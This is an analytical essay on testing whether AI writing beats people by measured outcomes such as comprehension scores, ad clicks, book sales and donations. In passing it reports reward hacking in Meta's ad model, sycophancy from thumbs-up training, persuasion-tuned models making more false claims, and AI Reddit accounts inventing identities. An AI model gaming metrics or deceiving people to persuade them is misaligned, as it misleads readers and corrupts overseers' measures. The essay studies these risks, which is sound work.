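Secret questions can still be predictable. If a company trained a model on comprehension scores, the model might learn that examiners usually ask for definitions, numbers and the main finding. It could then repeat these and give less space to the reasoning that connects them. Readers would score well but be unable to apply what they had read.

The Google trial shows how hard it is to keep questions independent of the text. The largest gain, 38 points, was on a question about a lung disease. The correct answer mentioned "scarring", a word in Gemini's version but not in the original, which had only "fibrosis". Gemini hadn't seen the question, but Gemini and the researchers had both written in plain language. Some readers may have found the answer by matching the words, while others may have learned what fibrosis is, which a simplified text should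 teach them. A question about an unfamiliar case, such as why a particular patient is short of breath, would help distinguish the two.

Leaving out qualifications can also make a text easier. The original passage about the lung disease called it "increasingly recognized", and Gemini changed this to "becoming more common". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without it becoming more common. Neither question about the passage covered this point, so the error did not affect the scores. Gemini made a milder change to a passage from Darwin, who wrote that cultivated plants and animals "generally differ much more" from one another than wild ones do. Gemini shortened this to "differ more".

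Guidroz and colleagues tried to prevent this when developing the system. They revised Gemini's instructions 824 times, using one model to score readability from 1 to 10 and another to look for lost, added or distorted claims. They subtracted a tenth of the total error penalty from the readability score, so a lost nuance lowered the result by 0.2 points and a false addition by 0.4. A one-point improvement in readability could therefore offset five lost nuances. They say it is unclear whether readers did worse on some questions after simplification because of chance or because Gemini had distorted the facts.

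Some older evidence suggests that simplicity and accuracy conflict. In *FactPICO* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote simpler summaries of medical trials than a weaker model, Alpaca, but added more false information. Summaries tailored to a reader may carry a similar risk. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a reader's profile, medical literature supported 51% of the explanations it added, down from 64% without the profile. A model checked each claim against only five snippets, so many of the unsupported explanations may have been true.

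An expert can check the text instead. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), a legal professional who knew the cases read every AI summary of the US Supreme Court opinions in the experiment. Examiners could also write questions about the qualifications, such as which patients a drug doesn't help, so that a text that left them out would lose marks.

If most readers answer every question correctly, the test is saturated. Many participants in *ReLay* had perfect scores with the chatbot, so a better explanation couldn't have raised their scores. Harder questions usually fix this, and someone can write them without being able to write an explanation that would help readers answer them. For example, an examiner can know the solution to a difficult physics problem and still be a poor physics teacher. Comprehension tests therefore have an advantage over opinion-based tests, because the examiner doesn't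 have to recognise the better text.

These tests also took place soon after the reading or teaching. Participants in the Google trial answered immediately, even when they could no longer see the text, so the trial tested short-term memory at most. People read a medicine leaflet or a lesson on compound interest to use it weeks later, and the version that scores higher on an immediate test may not be the one they remember best. They might forget an easy text sooner than one that made them work something out. Researchers could check this by testing the same readers again after a month, though some would drop out.

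Comprehension tests can support claims about how well a model writes leaflets, textbooks and news reports, but no choice of questions would let them show that it writes better fiction than any human. Readers of a plain summary of *Hamlet* might answer more questions about the plot than people who had read the play, but nobody would say the summary was better written. Poems and novels are often difficult on purpose, and part of the pleasure is in working them out or in never being quite sure what they mean.

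### Simulated readers

A developer who wants to test thousands of drafts can't recruit new readers for each one, and might use language models instead. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared such simulated readers with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged roughly 8 to 11, using about 71,000 of the pupils' answers to reading-comprehension questions. The researchers told six models to answer like a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes.

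The pupils got 69% of the questions right. The models got between 96% and 98.5%, and the more capable models were usually further from the pupils. Model scores this high leave almost no room to show that one explanation is clearer than another.

Balog and Bakken then limited what the models could remember. In one version, the model read the text once and wrote down up to four facts. In the other, it saw the question first and wrote down up to two relevant facts. In both versions, the model then had to answer from its notes, without the text. The table shows how far each simulation's score was from the pupils' average, and how closely the questions' difficulty for the simulation correlated with their difficulty for the pupils.

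| Who answered | Distance from pupils' average (points) | Correlation with pupils' difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second group of pupils | 3 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 31 | 0.41 |
| Models told to act like pupils | 27–30 | 0.24–0.33 |
| Models with up to four facts | 3–13 | 0.22–0.38 |
| Models with up to two facts, chosen for the question | 23–28 | 0.29–0.46 |

Limiting the models' memory to four facts produced fairly realistic average scores, but the models still did badly on different questions from the pupils. Random guessing predicted which questions pupils would find hard better than any of the models that only acted like pupils. This is probably because true-or-false questions are easier to guess than questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found harder. The best simulation predicted difficulty only slightly better than guessing did.

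Predicting which questions readers will find hard matters for testing explanations, because a writer improves a text by finding the places where readers get lost. If a simulated reader fails in different places, its results will lead to the wrong changes. A model trained on its scores would learn to write for a reader who holds four facts in memory and has a very large vocabulary, a combination no real reader has.

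Simulations may be more useful for coarse comparisons. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) revisits an experiment in which people learned to predict blood alcohol levels with the help of one of three kinds of explanation. Eight models, working on an artificial version of the task, each ranked the three kinds in the same order as the people had. Three items have six possible orders, so a single model would match by chance one time in six. Eight matches are better evidence than one, but models with similar tendencies aren't eight independent tests.

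Developers could reasonably use simulated readers to discard the worst drafts, then use human readers for the final comparison. Simulated readers are least trustworthy on the drafts that matter most to a claim of superhuman writing, because researchers can only check the simulations on texts that people have already read and answered questions about.

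## Clicks and popularity as a check on appeal

Companies that publish online don't need to simulate or recruit readers, because millions of people already see their text and their clicks are recorded. The *click-through rate* of an advertisement or headline is the number of clicks it gets divided by the number of times people see it. Like a comprehension score, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing. Someone may click on an ad for a bookshop without ever thinking about the ad's prose.

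### Meta's advertising model

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta (2025) used click-through rates to train a model that writes ads. Meta offers advertisers a feature that suggests other versions of an ad's text. The advertiser can edit the suggestions, ignore them, or run up to five versions. When Meta launched the feature in November 2023, its model had only been trained to imitate examples of rewritten ads.

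To find out what people click on, the researchers collected about 7 million pairs of older ads whose texts advertisers had written themselves. The ads in each pair had the same image, title and intended audience, and differed only in the main text. Facebook had shown each text at least 2,000 times, and the one with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner. They then trained a reward model to predict the winners using the Bradley-Terry formula.

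On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner only about 57% of the time. This is better than it sounds, because many of the recorded winners must have won by luck. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. If Facebook shows each one 2,000 times, the text with the lower rate will get more clicks about a third of the time, so even a perfect judge would often pick the recorded loser.

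The researchers then trained the ad-writing model on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for length. The scores kept rising, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant, another case of reward hacking. To choose a version from before this happened, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings. So they still needed people's opinions to tell when the click-based score had become unreliable.

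From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the chosen version, AdLlama, or an improved imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their ads. After adjustment for differences between the advertisers, AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of about 13%.

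The test compared AdLlama only with another small model, and advertisers in both groups could also run their own text, so the result is weak evidence of whether AdLlama writes better ads than a professional copywriter. Part of the gain may also have come from the number of ads rather than better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama ran 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Meta's system favours whichever versions do best. Having more versions to choose from can improve the winner even if the average version is no better.

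Meta could test a superhuman claim with a similar experiment by replacing the imitation model's texts with ones by admired copywriters and running both sets in otherwise identical ads. By the formula used for comprehension tests, distinguishing a 3.3% click rate from a 3.1% one takes about 160,000 views of each text. That many views would be expensive for a university but not for Meta.

### Tests against people

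Tests that include human writers have had mixed results. A later version of *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019) reports a live test of 20 health ads in 2020, in which machine-written ads got about 28% fewer clicks than human-written ones. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral ran ads on X, some made by pairs of people and others by people working with GPT-4o. After 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks, they found no overall difference between the two groups of ads. An AI judge had rated the text of the human-AI ads more highly, but the higher ratings didn't lead to more clicks.

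*Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan in which experts and non-experts wrote social media ads. Experts who had a language model draft their ads got fewer clicks than experts who worked alone, so at the time experts apparently wrote better ads without the model's drafts. *Harnessing Abundance* suggests that the drafts anchored the experts to generic ideas. Non-experts who wrote their own ads and asked the model for feedback caught up with the experts.

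The closest test against professionals measured purchases, which cost readers money, as donations do. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes three randomised trials by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu at Wine Access, an online wine retailer. Its 27,500 newsletter subscribers normally get two emails a day, each about one wine. For two weeks at a time, they received emails written by the company's three salaried writers, emails written by a model, emails drafted by a model and edited by a person, or no newsletter. The staff writers spent about three hours on each email.

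In two of the trials, the researchers used a model trained on the company's most successful emails, and it did about as well as the staff. In the third, they gave Claude a simple prompt, and Claude did significantly better than the staff. The projected annual profit on the featured wines was about $5.5 million with Claude and $5 million with the staff. But the article attributes the advantage partly to Claude's copy and partly to lower overheads, so it's unclear how much of the extra half-million came from customers responding to the writing.

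The AI emails' advantage may have come from their length and structure rather than their sentences. Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* says that they tended to be shorter and brought readers to the "Buy Now" button sooner. Staff writers told to do the same might have sold as much. The staff writers were also just three employees of one company, not the best copywriters available. Still, emails that a model wrote from a simple prompt outsold, or at least matched, those by people who wrote such emails for a living. The trial's registration, *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (2025), dates it to February and March 2025, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since.

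Some studies only ask people which ad they would click. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that AI ads received 51.14% of such choices and human ads 48.86%. The study surveys preferences, so it has the weaknesses of any other vote and lacks the main advantage of a real click.

### What a headline test establishes

Upworthy, an American website that promoted socially meaningful stories, tested headlines on its visitors. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. For each article, editors put together several "packages" of a headline and an image. The site showed each visitor one package at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked.

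Because the assignment was random, if two packages had the same image and one got far more clicks, the headline must have been the reason. This is stronger evidence than comparing the click-through rates of two published articles, which may have had different subjects and audiences. But the randomisation failed from June 2013 to January 2014, when the site's software seems to have served only one package at a time. Matias and colleagues marked those tests so researchers can exclude them.

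Even a properly randomised test can be too small. The archive averages about 3,600 views per package and a click-through rate of 1.5%. At those averages, a test has a 90% chance of detecting a better headline only if it raises the rate to about 2.6%. As in the Arena, the highest scorer also tends to look better than it is, by about 16% on average if five headlines are equally good. Upworthy's editors also watched the results come in and stopped when they were satisfied, which makes it more likely that a headline won by chance.

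Enough views solve these problems, but another remains because readers click on a headline before reading the article. *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes how Upworthy's founders renamed a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" as "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video drew 17 million views. The new title presumably made more people want to watch the video without changing its quality.

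A click also doesn't show whether people read the article, believed it or thought it worth their time. Suppose 2% of visitors click on a plain headline and 70% of them finish the article, while 3% click on a teasing headline and 30% finish. The teasing headline wins the test, but only nine of every thousand visitors who see it finish the article, compared with 14 for the plain one. Upworthy's archive can't show whether this happened, because it has the average length of visits to the whole site each day but nothing that connects a headline to what its readers did next.

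According to *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, testing helped Upworthy and similar sites discover the style now called clickbait. Other publishers copied it, one of Upworthy's founders apologised in 2015, and Facebook changed its recommendations in 2016 to show less of it. Facebook had evidently stopped treating a click as a good enough reason to show people an article, though this doesn't prove that readers regretted their clicks. *Reading dies in complexity* used the same Upworthy archive to argue that people who read news online prefer simple writing. But readers may well click on simpler headlines without preferring simpler articles.

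### After the click

A click records a reader's immediate reaction, as did the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Clicks seem to predict longer-lasting effects in some cases but not others. In *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025), researchers emailed more than a million customers of a video-game company in three randomised experiments. AI revisions raised the open rate by up to 22% and the click rate by up to 20%, but AI's effects on whether customers stayed with the company were inconsistent.

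Extra clicks can come with extra purchases, though. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* describes a study of ads on the Taboola network, in which people who clicked on AI-made ads were about as likely to buy something as people who clicked on human-made ones. The study was about images, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of writing. Its results also show why raw click rates mislead. MediaPost reports that the AI ads had an average click rate of 0.76% and the human ads 0.65%, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared ads from the same advertiser, campaign and day under strict controls.

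A publisher could measure the longer-term effect of headlines by randomly splitting its readers into two equal groups for six months. One group would always get the headlines that won on clicks, and the other would always get the headlines that editors thought described the articles best. If the first group clicked more but visited less often by the end, the click tests would have been choosing the wrong headlines. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but the researchers used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

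### Why sales are a noisy measure

Books are too long for clicks to be a good measure of their appeal, so the obvious measure is sales. Many people spend their own money on a bestseller, but they don't choose it independently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed how much people's influence on one another affects which songs become popular.

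Researchers built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", and each person saw only the download counts from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

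The hits differed across the eight worlds more than they would have if popularity depended only on the songs. The songs that did best among people choosing independently rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Popular songs were also more dominant when people could see the counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

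Suppose, as an extreme case, that two equally good books start with one sale each, and each new customer picks a book with a probability equal to its share of sales so far. A book that sells more early on by luck then attracts more customers, whose purchases attract still more. In the long run, the first book's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a one in five chance that one of the books takes more than 90% of the market. Adding customers doesn't even out the shares, as it would if they chose independently, because later customers copy earlier ones. Real buyers also have their own tastes, which is why the best songs rarely failed.

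The best songs had the least predictable share of downloads, and a claim that writing is superhuman would need precision at that top end. A novel that outsold every other might therefore be only one of several that could have done so. Salganik and colleagues point out that marketing and reviews would add noise beyond what the experiment contained. They also measured a song's quality only by its popularity among people who chose independently, so the experiment would have counted a song as bad if those teenagers overlooked its merits.

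### AI books on Amazon

Amazon now sells enough AI-written fiction for researchers to study how well it sells. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre novels and other fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, the AI detector also used in the MFA study, and compared sales up to 90 days after publication.

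| Text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books in the last group sold about half as many copies on average as books with no flagged text. A few did very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year. None of the books carried a disclosure about whether they contained AI text, so buyers' prejudice against AI probably isn't the main reason for the weaker sales.

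*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) also found that books containing AI text attracted fewer readers, but most of the difference came from which authors used AI, so we can't conclude that AI prose is half as appealing. Someone who has never written a novel and publishes a dozen in a year would probably sell few copies of each anyway. Pangram may also have misclassified some books, since it missed almost all the fine-tuned excerpts in the MFA study.

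The success of the bestsellers doesn't show that their prose is good either. Books with more than 25% AI text had about a fifth of sales by the second quarter of 2026, up from almost none in early 2023, but there were also far more of them. Publishing more books produces more hits even if the average book doesn't improve. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated sales appeal partly from the number of ratings each book received. The first version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, called this a measure of usage or quality. The revised title replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which better describes the measure.

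### Whether readers finish

For fiction, the number of pages people read is a better measure of appeal than sales, because readers decide whether to continue after they have seen the prose. Neither study of Amazon includes this data. Amazon must have much of it, since it pays Kindle Unlimited authors by the number of pages subscribers read. Published completion rates for books with and without AI text would be useful, though they would still depend on who chose each book and what they expected.

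An experiment could avoid that problem by giving unlabelled novels to readers at random and letting them stop whenever they liked. Small differences would add up over a long book. If 97% of the remaining readers continue after each of 30 chapters, 40% will finish. If 98% continue, 55% will. Detecting that difference takes about 250 readers per novel, while detecting the one-point difference after a single chapter takes about 5,100. This test would also catch repetition that readers of a 450-word excerpt would never notice.

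Completion rates would be easy to exploit, however. A model trained on them could end every chapter with a cliffhanger, and people would keep reading for the same reason they clicked on Upworthy's headlines, to find out what happened. Many readers also abandon *Ulysses*, and a simpler book that more of them finish isn't necessarily better. Researchers could check a year later how many readers had reread the novel or bought a copy for someone else. Cliffhangers probably wouldn't increase either number, because those readers would already know how the story ended.

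## Persuasion and donations: beating experts on a measured outcome

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that language models were better than elite debaters and professional fundraisers at changing people's minds about policies and getting them to donate money. Both take more than clicking on a headline. The study comes closer than the trials of ads, summaries or tutoring to showing that AI is superhuman in the outcome sense, but the models persuaded people through conversation rather than a finished text.

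### The contest

The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Altogether, 6,923 people from Prolific had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. They were paid about £12 an hour.

The first three experiments were about ten UK policies. Before and after each conversation, participants answered three questions about a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average of their answers measured their attitude. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, to account for any change caused by talking to a chatbot or answering the same questions twice.

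The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 people selected through a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could research the issues in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The third experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by giving information.

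In the first two experiments, the models moved attitudes 13.9 points further than the control conversations did. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and, in the third experiment, the canvassers by 5.9. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The AI's lead shrank to 4.1 points.

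### Real money

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants had a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Claude's instructions were to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. Claude's lead of 14.7p has a 95% confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The ratio also compares increases over the control group, so Claude didn't triple the total amount given.

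These results fit the outcome sense of superhuman well. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their main measures and planned analyses before collecting the data, so they couldn't pick whichever measure made the AI look best. The donation result was an amount of money, not anyone's opinion of Claude's messages. The opponents were skilled, prepared and well paid. The attitude scores are weaker evidence, because people may say they agree to be polite. Politeness can affect donations too, especially when people are giving away a pound they have just received, but donating still costs them money.

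### Were these the best human persuaders?

None of the debaters or other people in the first two experiments beat the AI's average. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 points below the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that another person drawn from any of these groups would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the AI's average.

That calculation covers only people like those tested. The researchers accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and so might people whom the participants already knew and trusted. Debaters and canvassers mostly practise on live audiences, so typing to a stranger is probably not what they do best. The website stopped them from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human messages but may have slowed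 people down.

The experiment may also have given talented people little chance to stand out. The researchers estimated that persuaders within a group typically differed by only 0.7 points. If even a brilliant persuader can do only slightly better than an average one in a short text chat, beating everyone at it is weaker evidence about the upper limit of human skill. The estimate is rough because each debater had only about 18 conversations.

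### Speed and quantity

The second experiment also tested a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and take about as long to send them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

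The slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Patience doesn't seem to explain the unrestricted AI's advantage, because its conversations were hardly longer than the slowed-down AI's (6.5 turns against 6.4). The coached debaters' conversations averaged 4.7 turns. Multiplying turns by words per message gives roughly 280 words per conversation for a debater, 350 for the slowed-down AI and 1,900 for the unrestricted AI. The debaters matched the slowed-down AI with about a fifth fewer words, so there is no sign that the AI's sentences were more persuasive than theirs.

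The unrestricted AI seems to have won by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed-down AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and people. This is the simplest explanation of the tie, but it isn't conclusive, since the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random and the restriction changed speed and length together.

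### From conversations to finished texts

A persuader in conversation can respond to doubts that an essayist would have to anticipate. But an essayist can spend a week looking up facts, so an AI that can produce 37 claims in a few minutes has no obvious advantage over her. The study therefore supports the claim that AI is superhuman at persuading strangers in short text chats, at least compared with these experts. It gives little reason to think AI writes better speeches, appeals or editorials than the best people.

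Earlier studies of persuasive writing found no clear advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled direct comparisons of human and AI messages and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The studies dated from 2023 to 2025, so newer models might do better.

Finished texts also persuade less than conversations, even when the same model produces both. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, a gap of 2.94 points. This implies that the message moved attitudes by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10.

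Finished appeals would be fairly easy to test. Experimenters could commission fundraising letters of equal length from a model and from admired fundraisers, send each participant one letter at random, and compare how much participants donate from a £1 bonus. Donations in the canvasser experiment imply a standard deviation of about 43p. If donations in response to the letters varied as much, experimenters would need about 1,550 readers per letter for a 90% chance of detecting a 5p difference. At £1 for the bonus and £1 for five minutes' reading per participant, comparing two letters would cost roughly £6,200. As with the medical summaries, a claim about the writers, rather than about two particular letters, would require testing many letters.

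### Does the result hold up elsewhere?

The four experiments gave consistent results across different tasks and opponents, and the researchers have released their data and code. But all four experiments come from one group, and none of the other studies described here repeats the comparison with experts. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports the nearest earlier result, from debates between GPT-4 and study participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the debates that weren't ties.

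Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that results like these don't carry over to the real world. He points out that every political campaign can use these models, so we should see evidence of it if they are superhuman persuaders, and he finds none. This is a good objection to predictions about elections, but a weaker one to the experiments, because the participants were paid to take part, whereas few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes reading a chatbot's case for a policy. However, good writers also have to keep the attention of people who are free to leave, and the experiments hardly tested that.

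The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes an unauthorised field experiment by the University of Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers reported success rates of 17% to 18% for two kinds of AI account, compared with about 3% for people. These figures need care. The AI accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, so the higher rates must count something other than single comments. People who post on this forum have also asked to hear the other side, which most readers haven't.

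The effects in the expert study mostly faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments answered the attitude questions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was still statistically significant. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

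To show that AI changes minds more lastingly than experts do, a study would therefore have to detect a gap of 1.5 points instead of 5.6. That takes about 14 times as many people, before allowing for dropouts.

### More persuasive and less accurate

An appeal can raise more money by making a better case or by including a shocking, made-up statistic, and counting donations doesn't distinguish between the two. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as getting around that process by deceiving them. If a model gets better results by manipulating people, few readers would call its writing better.

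The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that this is a practical problem. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, and then had another model check 466,769 of the models' claims using web searches. Its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

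The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence, but this also made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

Training for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at every turn. With the smaller and larger versions of Llama, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model worked as intended, since it had learned to predict only persuasion.

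The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. Attitudes would move by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. The model would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When told to make up information, a large Llama model made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make more mistakes when they try to fit in more facts. Either way, someone who judged these models only by their effect on attitudes would have preferred the less accurate ones.

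A claim of superhuman persuasion should also specify which outcome it means. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people to support and sign real petitions. Of eight strategies, instructing the model to give information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. The strategies' effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of only 0.18. With just eight strategies, the true correlation could still be strong, but it would be unwise to assume that a text that changes more minds also leads to more action.

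### Adding an accuracy check

One remedy is to count a persuasive success only if the text is also accurate. Checking accuracy takes much less time for finished texts than for conversations. If a fact-checker needed five minutes per claim, checking 1,000 conversations with 37 claims each would take about 3,100 hours. A fundraising letter with 15 claims would take an hour and a quarter, however many people read it. A model can check conversations with less human work, as one did in the 2025 study, but people should recheck a sample of its verdicts.

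Being accurate might also reduce the AI's advantage. In the 2025 study, each extra claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion. If that relationship is causal, deleting the six or seven false claims from the most persuasive conversations would lower their effect by about 2 points out of 15.9. Another reason to check accuracy is that some models in the expert study were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

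A text can still mislead people without making a false claim. A letter might describe one child whose life a charity saved and leave out that most of the charity's money goes on administration. Fact-checkers would also have to look for important omissions, and they will disagree more about those than about a date or a statistic.

### Asking readers later

Another condition is that readers should still approve of having been persuaded after they have had time to think and know how it happened. The deltas on Reddit show why knowing how it happened matters. Some of the AI accounts invented identities, including a male survivor of sexual assault and a former surrogate mother. A reader might award a delta because the commenter seemed to have lived through the events, then want to take it back on learning that the story was made up.

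Researchers could contact donors a month later, tell them who wrote the appeal and which claims were false or misleading, and ask whether they would make the same donation again. This would take time, a second payment and a large sample, and some donors wouldn't reply. If 80% of donors who read a human appeal would donate again, compared with 75% of those who read the AI's, detecting the difference would take about 1,460 donors in each group. The canvasser experiment had only 1,528 participants who talked to Claude and 1,019 who talked to canvassers, and not all of them donated.

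This check also depends on people's opinions, which measuring donations was supposed to avoid. Donors can judge their own decision more easily than they can judge whether a text is well written, but their approval can still be unreliable. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had people write a paragraph giving their political opinion, then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Yet blinded readers judged the writers to be more extreme when reading the AI versions, an impression most of the writers had said they didn't want to give. Warning another group about this kind of distortion didn't reliably change how often they chose the AI's text.

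Those writers were approving words published under their own names, while donors would be judging gifts they had already made. Donors might be more careful as a result, or less careful because they wouldn't want to admit a mistake. People also learn less from a general warning than from a list of the false claims in the letter they read. Researchers could test whether donors' approval is informative by including a few deliberately misleading appeals. If donors approved of those as often as the honest ones, even after reading the corrections, their approval of the AI's appeals would be very weak evidence that they were honest.
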